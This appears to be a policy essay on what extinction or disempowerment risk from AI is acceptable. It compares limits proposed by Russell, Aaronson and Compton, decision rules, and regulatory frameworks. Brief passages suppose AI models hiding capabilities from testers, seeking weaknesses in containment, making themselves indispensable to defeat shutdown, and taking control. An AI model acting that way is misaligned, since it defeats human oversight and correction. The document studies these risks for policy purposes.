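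Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that any correction is necessary. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history but is in no danger from its disasters. The Martian can treat a long period without extinction as evidence that the risk is low. A human with the same information differs only in knowing "I am the human", which has no bearing on the risk. In his view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it for granted that observers arose, and so overlook that their existence is evidence of a low risk. Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on a disputed question about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, but the comparison with the Martian is persuasive.

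Even if Thomas is right, survival is weak evidence that a project meets a very strict limit, because the record is too short. To support a bound of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year at the 10% level, humanity would need to have survived for 2.3 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 160,000 times the age of the universe. Humanity's survival record also does not cover new dangers. By the same standard, surviving 80 years with nuclear weapons rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 1 in 35.

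### Why AI is harder

No natural process has tested the safety of advanced AI. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) describes how researchers estimate asteroid risk from past impacts, or multiply the probabilities of the steps in a chain of events when each step has a precedent. Where such evidence is sparse, the result depends heavily on the researcher's prior beliefs. By the standard used for nuclear weapons, four years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only annual risks above 44%, and later models may be much more capable.

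Laboratory tests fill only part of this gap. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that developers cannot directly test for catastrophic loss of control, and that it is hard to know which observable behaviour would indicate the danger. Häggström adds that a model capable of deceiving its testers could hide its capabilities, so testers can rely on the results only if they can trust the model. One proposal is to design AI that developers can mathematically prove is safe. A proof could remove calculation errors, but its assumptions about the world could still be wrong.

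Attempts to quantify confidence in AI safety arguments show that it is far below what the strictest risk limits require. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined seven components of an argument that an AI system could not assist cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expected to be very hard to achieve. Reducing doubt about the conclusion to 1 in a million would require reducing doubt about each component to about 1 in 7 million. Several independent arguments might provide more confidence than a single argument whose components must all hold.

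*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example with a more modest target, which is to show that a coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, or about 1 in 2,500 over a year. The paper argues only that a developer could show this once the planned controls and evidence were in place.

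### Rules that need no precise probability

People have to make decisions about AI before precise figures are available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people must use rough and disputed probabilities when they cannot avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also an option with risks. Some decision rules require even less information than rough probabilities.

One rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It requires only a list of possible outcomes, but it treats a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of extinction the same as a 50% chance. It also cannot rank the options when all of them could end in extinction.

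A regulator could instead forbid a class of action while a credible route to catastrophe remains. This rule would permit everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, and researchers would examine specific mechanisms, as they did in the collider reviews. But calling a route "credible" still implies a rough probability threshold, and an argument that rules out a route may be flawed. New theories can also suggest new routes, as when physicists proposed that the LHC might make black holes after all. For AI, the ban could last indefinitely if nobody found a way to rule out loss of control.

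Bostrom favours maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe, a rule he calls "maxipok". It requires ranking the options by risk, not estimating an exact probability for each. It sets no upper limit on risk, so it would recommend an option with a 30% risk if every alternative were riskier. Taken literally, it would also require giving up any benefit, however large, for the slightest reduction in risk.

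The rules can give different answers for the same project. Suppose a project's extinction risk is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and that it would remove a 1 in 100 extinction risk from other dangers. Comparing worst outcomes gives a tie, because both choices could end in extinction. A ban on credible routes to extinction forbids the project, even though refusing it may be more dangerous. Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome doesn't settle the choice until someone can show whether the project's risk is above or below 1 in 100. That may be difficult, but it is far easier than showing that the risk is below 1 in 10¹⁵.

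## Figures proposed for acceptable extinction risk from AI, and their precedents

A few people have said how large a risk of extinction from AI they would accept, although nobody can yet show that a developer meets such a limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes 1 in 100 million per year. Scott Aaronson has said he might accept 2% in total. Over a century, Russell's limit adds up to about 1 in a million, so Aaronson's figure is about 20,000 times higher.

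### Russell's yearly limit

Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He gave his figure on 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move to become a for-profit company. In an exchange quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell was asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the extinction risk. He said that people need confidence that the risk is "comparable or better than the background risk that we ...". He thought the human race would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year.

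In an interview from late 2025, he reached a similar figure by starting from nuclear power. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* quotes the argument that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion.

The testimony is a version of the asteroid test for colliders, and Kent's objections to that test apply here too. The result also depends on which natural hazards are included. Kent put the extinction risk from large asteroids in the same range as Russell's limits. But if the background includes every natural hazard, the best upper bound inferred from humanity's survival is 1 in 870,000 per year, about 115 times looser than 1 in 100 million.

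The nuclear argument makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, but extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people. With a world population of 8 billion, an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year means 80 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1 in a billion means eight. A meltdown with an annual probability of 1 in 10 million would have to kill 800 million people to match the first figure and 80 million to match the second. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, the extinction limit would have to be 1 in 8 trillion per year for the expected deaths to be equal.

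Anyone who accepts 1 in 10 million for a meltdown should want a much lower figure for extinction, but the comparison doesn't show that 1 in 100 million is low enough. Russell's looser limit is 8,000 times higher than the extended British criterion line allows.

A limit applied to each AI company would also allow a higher total risk than the same limit applied to the whole industry. For comparison, the world has more than 400 power reactors, so limiting each one's chance of a meltdown to 1 in 10 million per year would allow a meltdown somewhere about once in 25,000 years.

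A yearly limit suits the danger Russell describes, because that danger is ongoing. He told Whitworth that living with AI more powerful than humans would be like boarding a plane that never lands and has to work perfectly for ever.

### How far above the limit the risk might be

Russell also told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article gives estimates of the danger from three company heads: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Dividing these estimates by Russell's limits gives much larger ratios, from 10 million to 250 million, but this divides a total risk by a yearly one.

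Both ends of Russell's range imply the same actual risk, 1 in 1,000 per year, which adds up to about 10% over a century. Spreading the danger in Pichai's estimate over a hundred years therefore gives Russell's ratio, and spreading it over a shorter period gives a higher one.

| Total risk | Period | Annual risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 0.11% | 105,000 | 1.05 million |
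| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 | 2.9 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1.05 million | 10.5 million |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |

Few such estimates cover a stated period, but one from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, does. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%. On that estimate, Russell's ratio is about ten times too low.

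The estimates also describe different harms. Whitworth presents Amodei's 25% as the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity, while Axios reports it as the chance that things go "really, really badly", neither of which necessarily means extinction. Most of the danger would come from future systems, so Russell's remark is misleading if it refers to the models people use now.

More optimistic forecasts can still exceed the limit. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, about three percentage points of it from AI. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, three points is roughly 1 in 2,400 per year, or about 40,000 times Russell's looser limit. They also report that the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%. Even that might not be low enough, since the limit works out to only 0.0001%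 over a century.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Aaronson proposed his figure in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working at OpenAI on making its models safer. He imagines that AI could answer all of humanity's greatest questions, so far as they have answers, and defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02". With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

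His figure is the risk he would accept for answers to questions such as the Riemann hypothesis (a problem about prime numbers), the quantum theory of gravity and the nature of consciousness. The more of these answers people can get from existing systems, the less they stand to gain from more dangerous ones, so the risk worth taking should fall.

Häggström describes the benefit differently, saying that Aaronson would accept a 2% risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. That is a separate argument, and it need not involve tolerating any extra risk. If AI created a 2% risk of extinction but removed a 3% risk from other causes, humanity would be safer with it. Aaronson mentions only knowledge in his original definition, although elsewhere in the post he hopes that AI might help with other crises.

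Many readers took the 2% risk that Aaronson would tolerate as his estimate of the actual risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had not said this, but then gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

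The estimate has little behind it. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson jokes that he used a "rigorous Bayesian methodology", taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might find sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might. That gives 2.2%, whereas an ordinary average would have given 25%. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that the least he can do is update his views, since he failed to see as far ahead as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book of that name and expect AI to kill everyone. If his estimate rose while his tolerance stayed at 2%, the risk would no longer be worth taking for the answers alone.

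*Should GPT exist?* also proposes a test based on harm that has already happened. Aaronson suggests that curiosity should outweigh fear until AI causes at least 0.001% of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the threshold for cars alone would be 12 deaths a year. The test is reasonable for ordinary products, but a system capable of killing everyone would pass it as long as it had caused little harm so far.

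His better argument is that refusing a technology can also be dangerous. He thinks campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so worsened climate change, even though they were certain they were protecting people. That is a reason to count the risks of refusal, but it doesn't favour 2% over any other figure.

### What the public expects

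Russell's figure is partly a claim about what people would accept, which surveys could test. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It gives aviation's risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, with about 150 deaths a year.

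The survey did not ask about extinction, and an aviation standard could mean several things if applied to it:

- If regulators allow the same number of expected deaths, 150 a year, the limit on extinction is about 1 in 53 million per year. This is within a factor of two of Russell's looser limit.
- If they allow the same individual risk as someone who takes ten flights a year, it is about 1 in 3 million per year.
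- If each new AI model counts as a flight, it is 1 in 30 million per release, or about 270 expected deaths each time.

The university adds that expert estimates of the risk from AI are 4,000 to 30,000 times higher than the risk from aviation. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by those figures gives 600,000 to 4.5 million deaths a year. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so the size of the gap depends on how the two risks are compared.

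The survey supports regulation better than it supports a specific risk figure. Noetel (2026), who worked on it, reports that nine in ten respondents would trust AI more with safeguards such as mandatory safety testing, independent audits and incident reporting. People can want these safeguards without having a view on whether a risk of 1 in 53 million is safe enough.

### Compton's three in a million

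The oldest precedent comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction among nitrogen nuclei in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Bethe described these events in a 1991 interview that Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

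Compton's figure became public in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck described a conversation with him in *The American Weekly*. According to Buck, Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and calculation then showed that it was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

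Later accounts often change Buck's figure of three in a million to one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, and so does The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Kent gives three in a million, as Buck does. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million meant 6,900 expected deaths, and one in three million would have meant about 770.

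Probably no one calculated either number. After the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. This time Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large.

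Bethe's two explanations blame different people. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. He had about three years to correct it before he died in 1962. But Buck also quotes him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which, taken literally, allows no risk at all.

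The physicists' written analysis, a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, contains no probability. It compares how fast heated air would lose energy with how fast fusion would release it. According to Physics Today, they called this ratio the "safety factor". At a factor of 2, the air loses energy twice as fast as it gains it, so the reaction dies out. The factor falls at high temperatures but stays above 1. To turn it into a probability, someone would have to estimate how likely the calculation was to be wrong by enough to bring the factor below 1. The report contains no such estimate.

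The report also appeared a year after the first test. Häggström treats its closing call for further work as a warning that the project ignored, but nobody could have read it in that form in July 1945. Bethe told Horgan that before the test he was completely certain ignition would not happen, and worried only that the bomb's initiator might fail. The case for going ahead therefore seems to have been that ignition was physically impossible, and physicists later used the same kind of argument to defend colliders.

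If Kent is right, Compton considered a risk of about three in a million barely acceptable in a war against Nazi Germany. This is weak support for any limit on AI risk, because it was one official's view of a single test, reported 14 years later, and he did not ask the people whose lives were at stake.

According to The Guardian, the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology propose that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", named after Compton, which is the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hopes a consensus among several companies on this probability would create the political will for global safety rules.

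A Compton constant is an estimate of risk, whereas Compton's own figure was supposedly a limit. Companies could therefore agree on a constant without saying what value would be acceptable. Publishing estimates would still expose disagreements and make it harder for a company to claim that it was simply confident. Häggström's example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how little a verbal assurance conveys. In its technical report, OpenAI said the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources autonomously, and called for further research on the risks.

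### Samples from Mars

Planners of missions to bring back rock from Mars have worked to a required limit of 1 in a million on the probability that a single unsterilised Martian particle escapes into the Earth's environment during a mission. The limit is meant to guard against the small chance that Mars has life that could do harm on Earth.

This requirement limits the chance of escape, which is only the first step towards a catastrophe, so it is an imperfect precedent for a limit on extinction risk. The particle would also have to carry a living organism, which would have to survive on Earth, spread and kill everyone. If each of those four steps had a 1 in 100 chance, a mission that just met the requirement would carry an extinction risk of 1 in 100 trillion. The true chances are unknown, which is one reason to regulate escape rather than extinction risk.

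The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the probability that a model under test copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. Engineers could at least study how the barriers fail. But unlike a Martian microbe, which would escape by accident, a capable model might look for weaknesses in its containment, so the failure rates measured on earlier models could be far lower than the rates for later ones.

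### The figures side by side

The table separates the three units and omits the break-even risks from economic models. The 1% monthly ceiling is an example from the AI Futures Project's proposal.

| Source | Yearly limit | Limit per decision | Total limit | Harm | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, testimony, December 2025 | 1 in 100 million | | | Extinction from AI | Similar to the risk from asteroids |
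| Russell, interview with Whitworth, late 2025 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | | | Extinction from AI | Stricter than for a nuclear meltdown |
| AI Futures Project, discussed by Gan, 2026 | About 11% per company (1% a month) | | | Existential catastrophe from AI | A ceiling for each leading company |
| Aaronson, February 2023 | | | 2% | Existential catastrophe | Answers to humanity's greatest questions |
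| Compton, as reported by Buck, 1959 | | 3 in a million per test | | Destruction of the Earth | Wartime need for the bomb |
| Mars sample requirement | | 1 in a million per mission | | Escape of one particle | Possible harmful life |
| Asteroid test for colliders | 1 in a billion | | | Extinction | Similar to a natural risk |
| Kent, 2000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | | | Extinction from a collider | Consistency with radiation policy |

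If companies released 30 advanced models a year, each with an independent risk equal to Compton's three in a million, the annual risk would be about 1 in 11,000. To keep the annual total within Russell's looser limit, each release could carry a risk of at most 1 in 3 billion.

Aaronson's 2% is about 1 in 5,000 per year if spread over a century. A single company that used its full allowance under the 1% monthly ceiling would pass a total of 2% in its third month.

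Much of the disagreement is about what people would get in return for the risk. Aaronson specifies a benefit, and Compton was trying to win a war. Russell's limits make no allowance for benefits, which suits a risk low enough for people to treat as background risk. Someone could consistently accept Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million for risks that a company imposes without asking anyone, and also think that an informed public might choose to accept more risk for a large enough benefit.

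### Whether anyone has adopted a limit

No government or leading AI developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on extinction risk. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that in early 2026 Russell urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. That would mean separate limits for, say, a cyberattack on communications, a small engineered pandemic and extinction.

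Political proposals have tended not to include a figure for acceptable risk. Whitworth mentions an October 2025 letter with 800 signatories, including Russell, that called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until it could be done safely. Axios reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a ban. A ban can start without a figure, but if it is to last only until development is safe, somebody eventually has to decide what counts as safe.

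Developers would struggle to show that they met Russell's limit even if they adopted it. Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Russell told the lawyers that the risk was very difficult to quantify, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. So in practice, his limit would stop development until the evidence improved.

Growiec and Prettner point out that industry leaders who give risk estimates of 10–25% have continued to develop AI. This doesn't prove that they find such a risk tolerable, because they may think that it would be no lower if their own company withdrew. Russell says that one chief executive described an arms race that no company could leave, and expected effective regulation only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Someone who believes that the risk will be 20% if their company withdraws and 19%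 if it stays has a reason to stay, even if they consider both risks intolerable.

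## Permanent disempowerment without mass deaths

Most of the limits proposed for AI cover extinction. But people could permanently lose control of their future while nearly all stayed alive, and some might live longer. The usual measures of risk would show little or no harm. A regulator who wanted to limit this outcome would need a different criterion, and the candidates all have serious gaps.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

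Suppose an AI system gains control of the networks that run power grids, payments and weapons, and defeats every attempt to remove it. Once people can no longer interfere, it leaves them alone. They keep their homes and families, but no election, strike or court ruling can change what the system does. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.

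People could also lose control without any such event and without any AI seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to serve people.

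Companies that insist on human oversight may lose out to rivals that let AI decide. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. As wages shrink, what people want has less influence on what companies produce.

Ideas have historically needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce and pass on most of a culture, this check on harmful ideas weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states.

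A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to keep its citizens productive and content. Automated police and soldiers do not refuse orders, and AI-drafted laws may become too complex for people to understand unaided. When people lose influence in one of these areas, it becomes harder to regain in the others. For example, if the state supports people who no longer earn wages, it gains economic power over the voters who are supposed to control it.

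Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outcompetes them for land, energy and materials, which could eventually lead to extinction. Relative disempowerment is the harder case for a regulator because growth and public services might both look excellent.

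Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. This process is also gradual, but it ends in a visible disaster. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without a trigger or a collapse.

Their argument is a forecast based on incentives, and its best historical evidence is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, draws the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia, whose citizens are a better example of relative disempowerment, since many live comfortably but have little say over their government. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already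 a democracy when it grew rich on oil and has remained one. Dependence on taxpayers is therefore not the only thing that keeps a government responsive, although every state so far has still needed human workers and soldiers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to restore it. Handing tasks to AI is not disempowerment in itself, and people who can still replace the system or revise the arrangement are not permanently disempowered.

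### What the usual measures show

Suppose an abrupt takeover has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year and would kill 100 people. The table compares it with an equally likely event that kills all 8 billion.

| Measure | Takeover that kills 100 people | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| British criterion line (0.01/N) | At the limit | 80 million times the limit |
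| Value of preventing it, at a VSL of $10 million | $100,000 a year | $8 trillion a year |

By these figures, a permanent takeover of the world is about as serious as an accident at a chemical plant. If the takeover killed nobody, all four measures would show no risk.

A cost-benefit analysis based on the value of a statistical life (VSL) can even count permanent disempowerment as a gain. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI that had taken control also improved medicine and cut deaths by a tenth, it would save 6 million lives a year. At $10 million each, the analysis would record a gain of $60 trillion a year and nothing for the loss of control, because VSL measures only the value of reducing the risk of death. This would be a proper use of VSL, which is meant for small changes in risk, because the average person's yearly risk of death would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage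 point.

### How much a death count might miss

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, published his guesses about the decade after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 20% probability that most people would die and a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future. The table uses the breakdown in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, with the last two rows calculated by subtraction.

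| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| AI takes over, but most people survive the decade | 11% |
| Humanity spoils its future in some other way | 15% |

Futures in which most people are still alive account for 26 of the 46 percentage points. A future in which a catastrophe killed 3 billion people would count among them, because "most" means more than half the population. Christiano warned that these figures were rough guesses that changed from day to day.

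Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated the risks from superhuman AI using reference classes, which are groups of past events that its arrival might resemble, such as the emergence of a more intelligent species or the invention of a threatening technology. Depending on how he combined them, the average probability was 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070 and 16% to 26% for AI control of the resources that people would otherwise have.

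The second figure is mainly an expected share of resources, so it is not a probability of takeover. A figure of 20% could mean a one in five chance that AI controls all resources, or a certainty that it controls a fifth of them. The figure also includes cases in which AI control is good for people. Freitas-Groff therefore expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two ranges.

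The gap between extinction and control also depends on the precedents. On his weighted averages, when a newly intelligent species emerged, about 6.7% of other species died out and the newcomer took about 6% of their resources, so this precedent shows no gap. Much of the gap comes from other precedents, such as governments and companies, which control about 20% of resources. But people run governments and companies, so that figure is weak evidence that AI would take control from people. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more generally that extinction from AI is far more unusual than the political upheavals for which forecasters normally seek precedents.

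Both sets of figures are one person's judgement from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. They are evidence that informed people think one outcome can happen without the other, but weaker evidence of how likely either outcome is now.

### Counting it as extinction

The simplest criterion applies one limit to the combined probability of extinction and permanent disempowerment. Under Russell's looser limit, that probability would have to stay below 1 in 100 million per year. Using Christiano's figures, the regulator would count all 46 percentage points instead of 20. The rule needs no new ethical input, and it stops a developer from meeting an extinction limit with a system that would take over but spare people's lives.

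A combined limit on extinction and disempowerment treats very different outcomes as equally bad. If one project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and another has a 1.5% chance of leaving everyone comfortable but powerless, the limit favours the first, though few people would choose it. Developers also get no credit for measures that would keep people alive after a takeover. And the limit covers some losses of control that would not be existential catastrophes on Greaves's definition.

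### Weighting by the value lost

A regulator could instead count disempowerment as a fraction of extinction. Let a future under human control be worth 100 and extinction be worth 0. If the future after a loss of control has an expected value of V, the share of value lost is

s = (100 − V)/100.

The combined limit is then p + sq ≤ L, where p is the annual probability of extinction, q is the annual probability of permanent disempowerment and L is the limit for extinction alone. The values and probabilities in this example are invented:

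| Future after control is lost | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 30% | 80 |
| Poor and stagnant | 50% | 20 |
| Lasting misery | 20% | −50 |

1. The expected value V is 24 + 10 − 10, or 24.
2. The share lost, s, is 0.76.
3. If L is 1 in 100 million per year and the hazard cannot cause extinction, the limit on disempowerment is 1 in 76 million per year.

This rule gives the correct choice between the two projects in the previous example. If the comfortable future is worth 80, s is 0.2, so a 1.5% chance of that future counts as a 0.3% chance of extinction.

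The limit is very sensitive to the value assigned to the worst futures. If lasting misery were worth −500 instead of −50, V would be −66, s would be 1.66, and the limit would tighten to 1 in 166 million, stricter than for extinction. If someone believed that AI would govern far better than people do and make the future worth 150, s would be −0.5, and a takeover would count as a benefit in the formula instead of a risk to limit.

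Nobody knows how to measure these values, and people with different ideas of a good life would choose different ones. But a regulator who uses the method has to state the judgement openly. Ignoring takeovers without mass deaths in effect sets s to zero, which assumes that people lose nothing of value when they permanently lose control.

### A right that benefits cannot outweigh

Some people would reject this weighing altogether, because they believe people have a right to govern themselves and that no amount of comfort or medical progress can compensate for taking it away. HSE's upper limits on individual risk are a precedent for this approach in safety regulation, since they generally apply whatever the benefits of an activity.

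Such a right prevents regulators from weighing benefits against the risk, but it does not set a limit on the risk. If it forbade every action with any chance of leading to disempowerment, it would forbid nearly everything. A regulator could borrow HSE's upper limit for the public and require each person's chance of permanently losing self-government to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Since everyone would lose it together, the same limit would apply to the probability that the whole world loses it, allowing a risk of about 1% over a century. As with extinction, this limit takes no account of how many people are exposed.

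Treating self-government as an absolute right can also mean accepting a much higher risk of extinction. Suppose that permanently handing control to AI would cut that risk from 10% to 1%. Refusing leaves a 90% chance that people go on governing themselves, while handing over control leaves none, so a strict defender of the right would refuse, even though this makes the risk that everyone dies nine percentage points higher. People who would rather be alive than in charge have good reason to reject a rule that imposes this choice on them.

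Another difficulty with a right to self-government is that large numbers of people already live under governments they cannot remove. This does not justify making the loss universal and permanent, but it means a regulator has to say how much self-government each person must keep, and many countries would fail that test today.

### Limits on warning signs

All three of these criteria require an estimate of the probability of disempowerment. A regulator could avoid needing one by limiting the loss of people's practical ability to correct, replace or switch off the systems they depend on. Keeping that ability has quasi-option value, because it lets people act on what they learn later.

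Suppose a country lets AI run its payment system on condition that human staff can take over within 30 days. The regulator holds a drill every year, and the staff need 5 days in the first year, 12 in the second and 26 in the third. The service still passes, but at that pace it will fail the next drill. The regulator therefore orders more training or a simpler system before then, without having to estimate the probability of an AI takeover.

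Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for society as a whole:

- the shares of output that come from human labour and from AI
- the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision
- the proportion of widely read or watched material that people create
- the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces

These indicators are easier to measure than the value of the distant future, but they are only indirect evidence of disempowerment. Wages could fall to a small share of output in a country whose citizens jointly own the machines and firmly control them. Conversely, people could sign off on every major decision without understanding any of them.

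The more serious problem is that nobody knows where to set the limits. Kulveit and colleagues list the points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. Knowing whether AI's capabilities are outgrowing people's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it does not settle the question either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that safeguards may still be adequate when the gap between the two widens, or already inadequate when it stays the same.

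A working off switch can also be useless if officials never dare to use it, as may happen when turning off a system would leave hospitals without power. An AI that makes itself indispensable would pass any test that checked only whether the switch was connected. Drills help because they test whether people can cope without the system. They also cost money and disrupt services, so companies and governments would be tempted to run them less often as dependence grew, even though that is when drills would matter most.

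### The European code and OpenAI's rules

Existing rules on loss of control mostly concern individual models. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) both address loss of control. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy that the research organisation METR wrote for a hypothetical developer, repeats that definition.

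This fits an abrupt takeover by a disobedient system but not gradual disempowerment, in which society could depend on AI too heavily to change course even if developers could redirect or shut down every model.

Developers that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk, based on what their models can do, and justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. The tiers need not use probability estimates. Developers must include a safety margin and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code itself does not set an unacceptable level of risk.

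Other parts of the code come closer to addressing disempowerment. When signatories look for dangers, they must consider risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power, and the code lists irreversibility among the features that can mark a systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four dangers: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For any other danger, a developer may use different criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable. Those criteria could include limits on warning signs, but a developer would first have to decide that society's dependence on AI was a risk stemming from its own model. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting expected these duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

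*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It described full safety cases, like those for aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

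OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring of models that staff use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. These measures apply to one company's models and would not show a regulator whether a country's courts or power stations could operate without them.

### If people live well or agree to it

People might be content without being in control. A wise and kind system might keep them healthier, safer and freer in daily life than most governments have, and it is hard to say that someone living this way has suffered a catastrophe.

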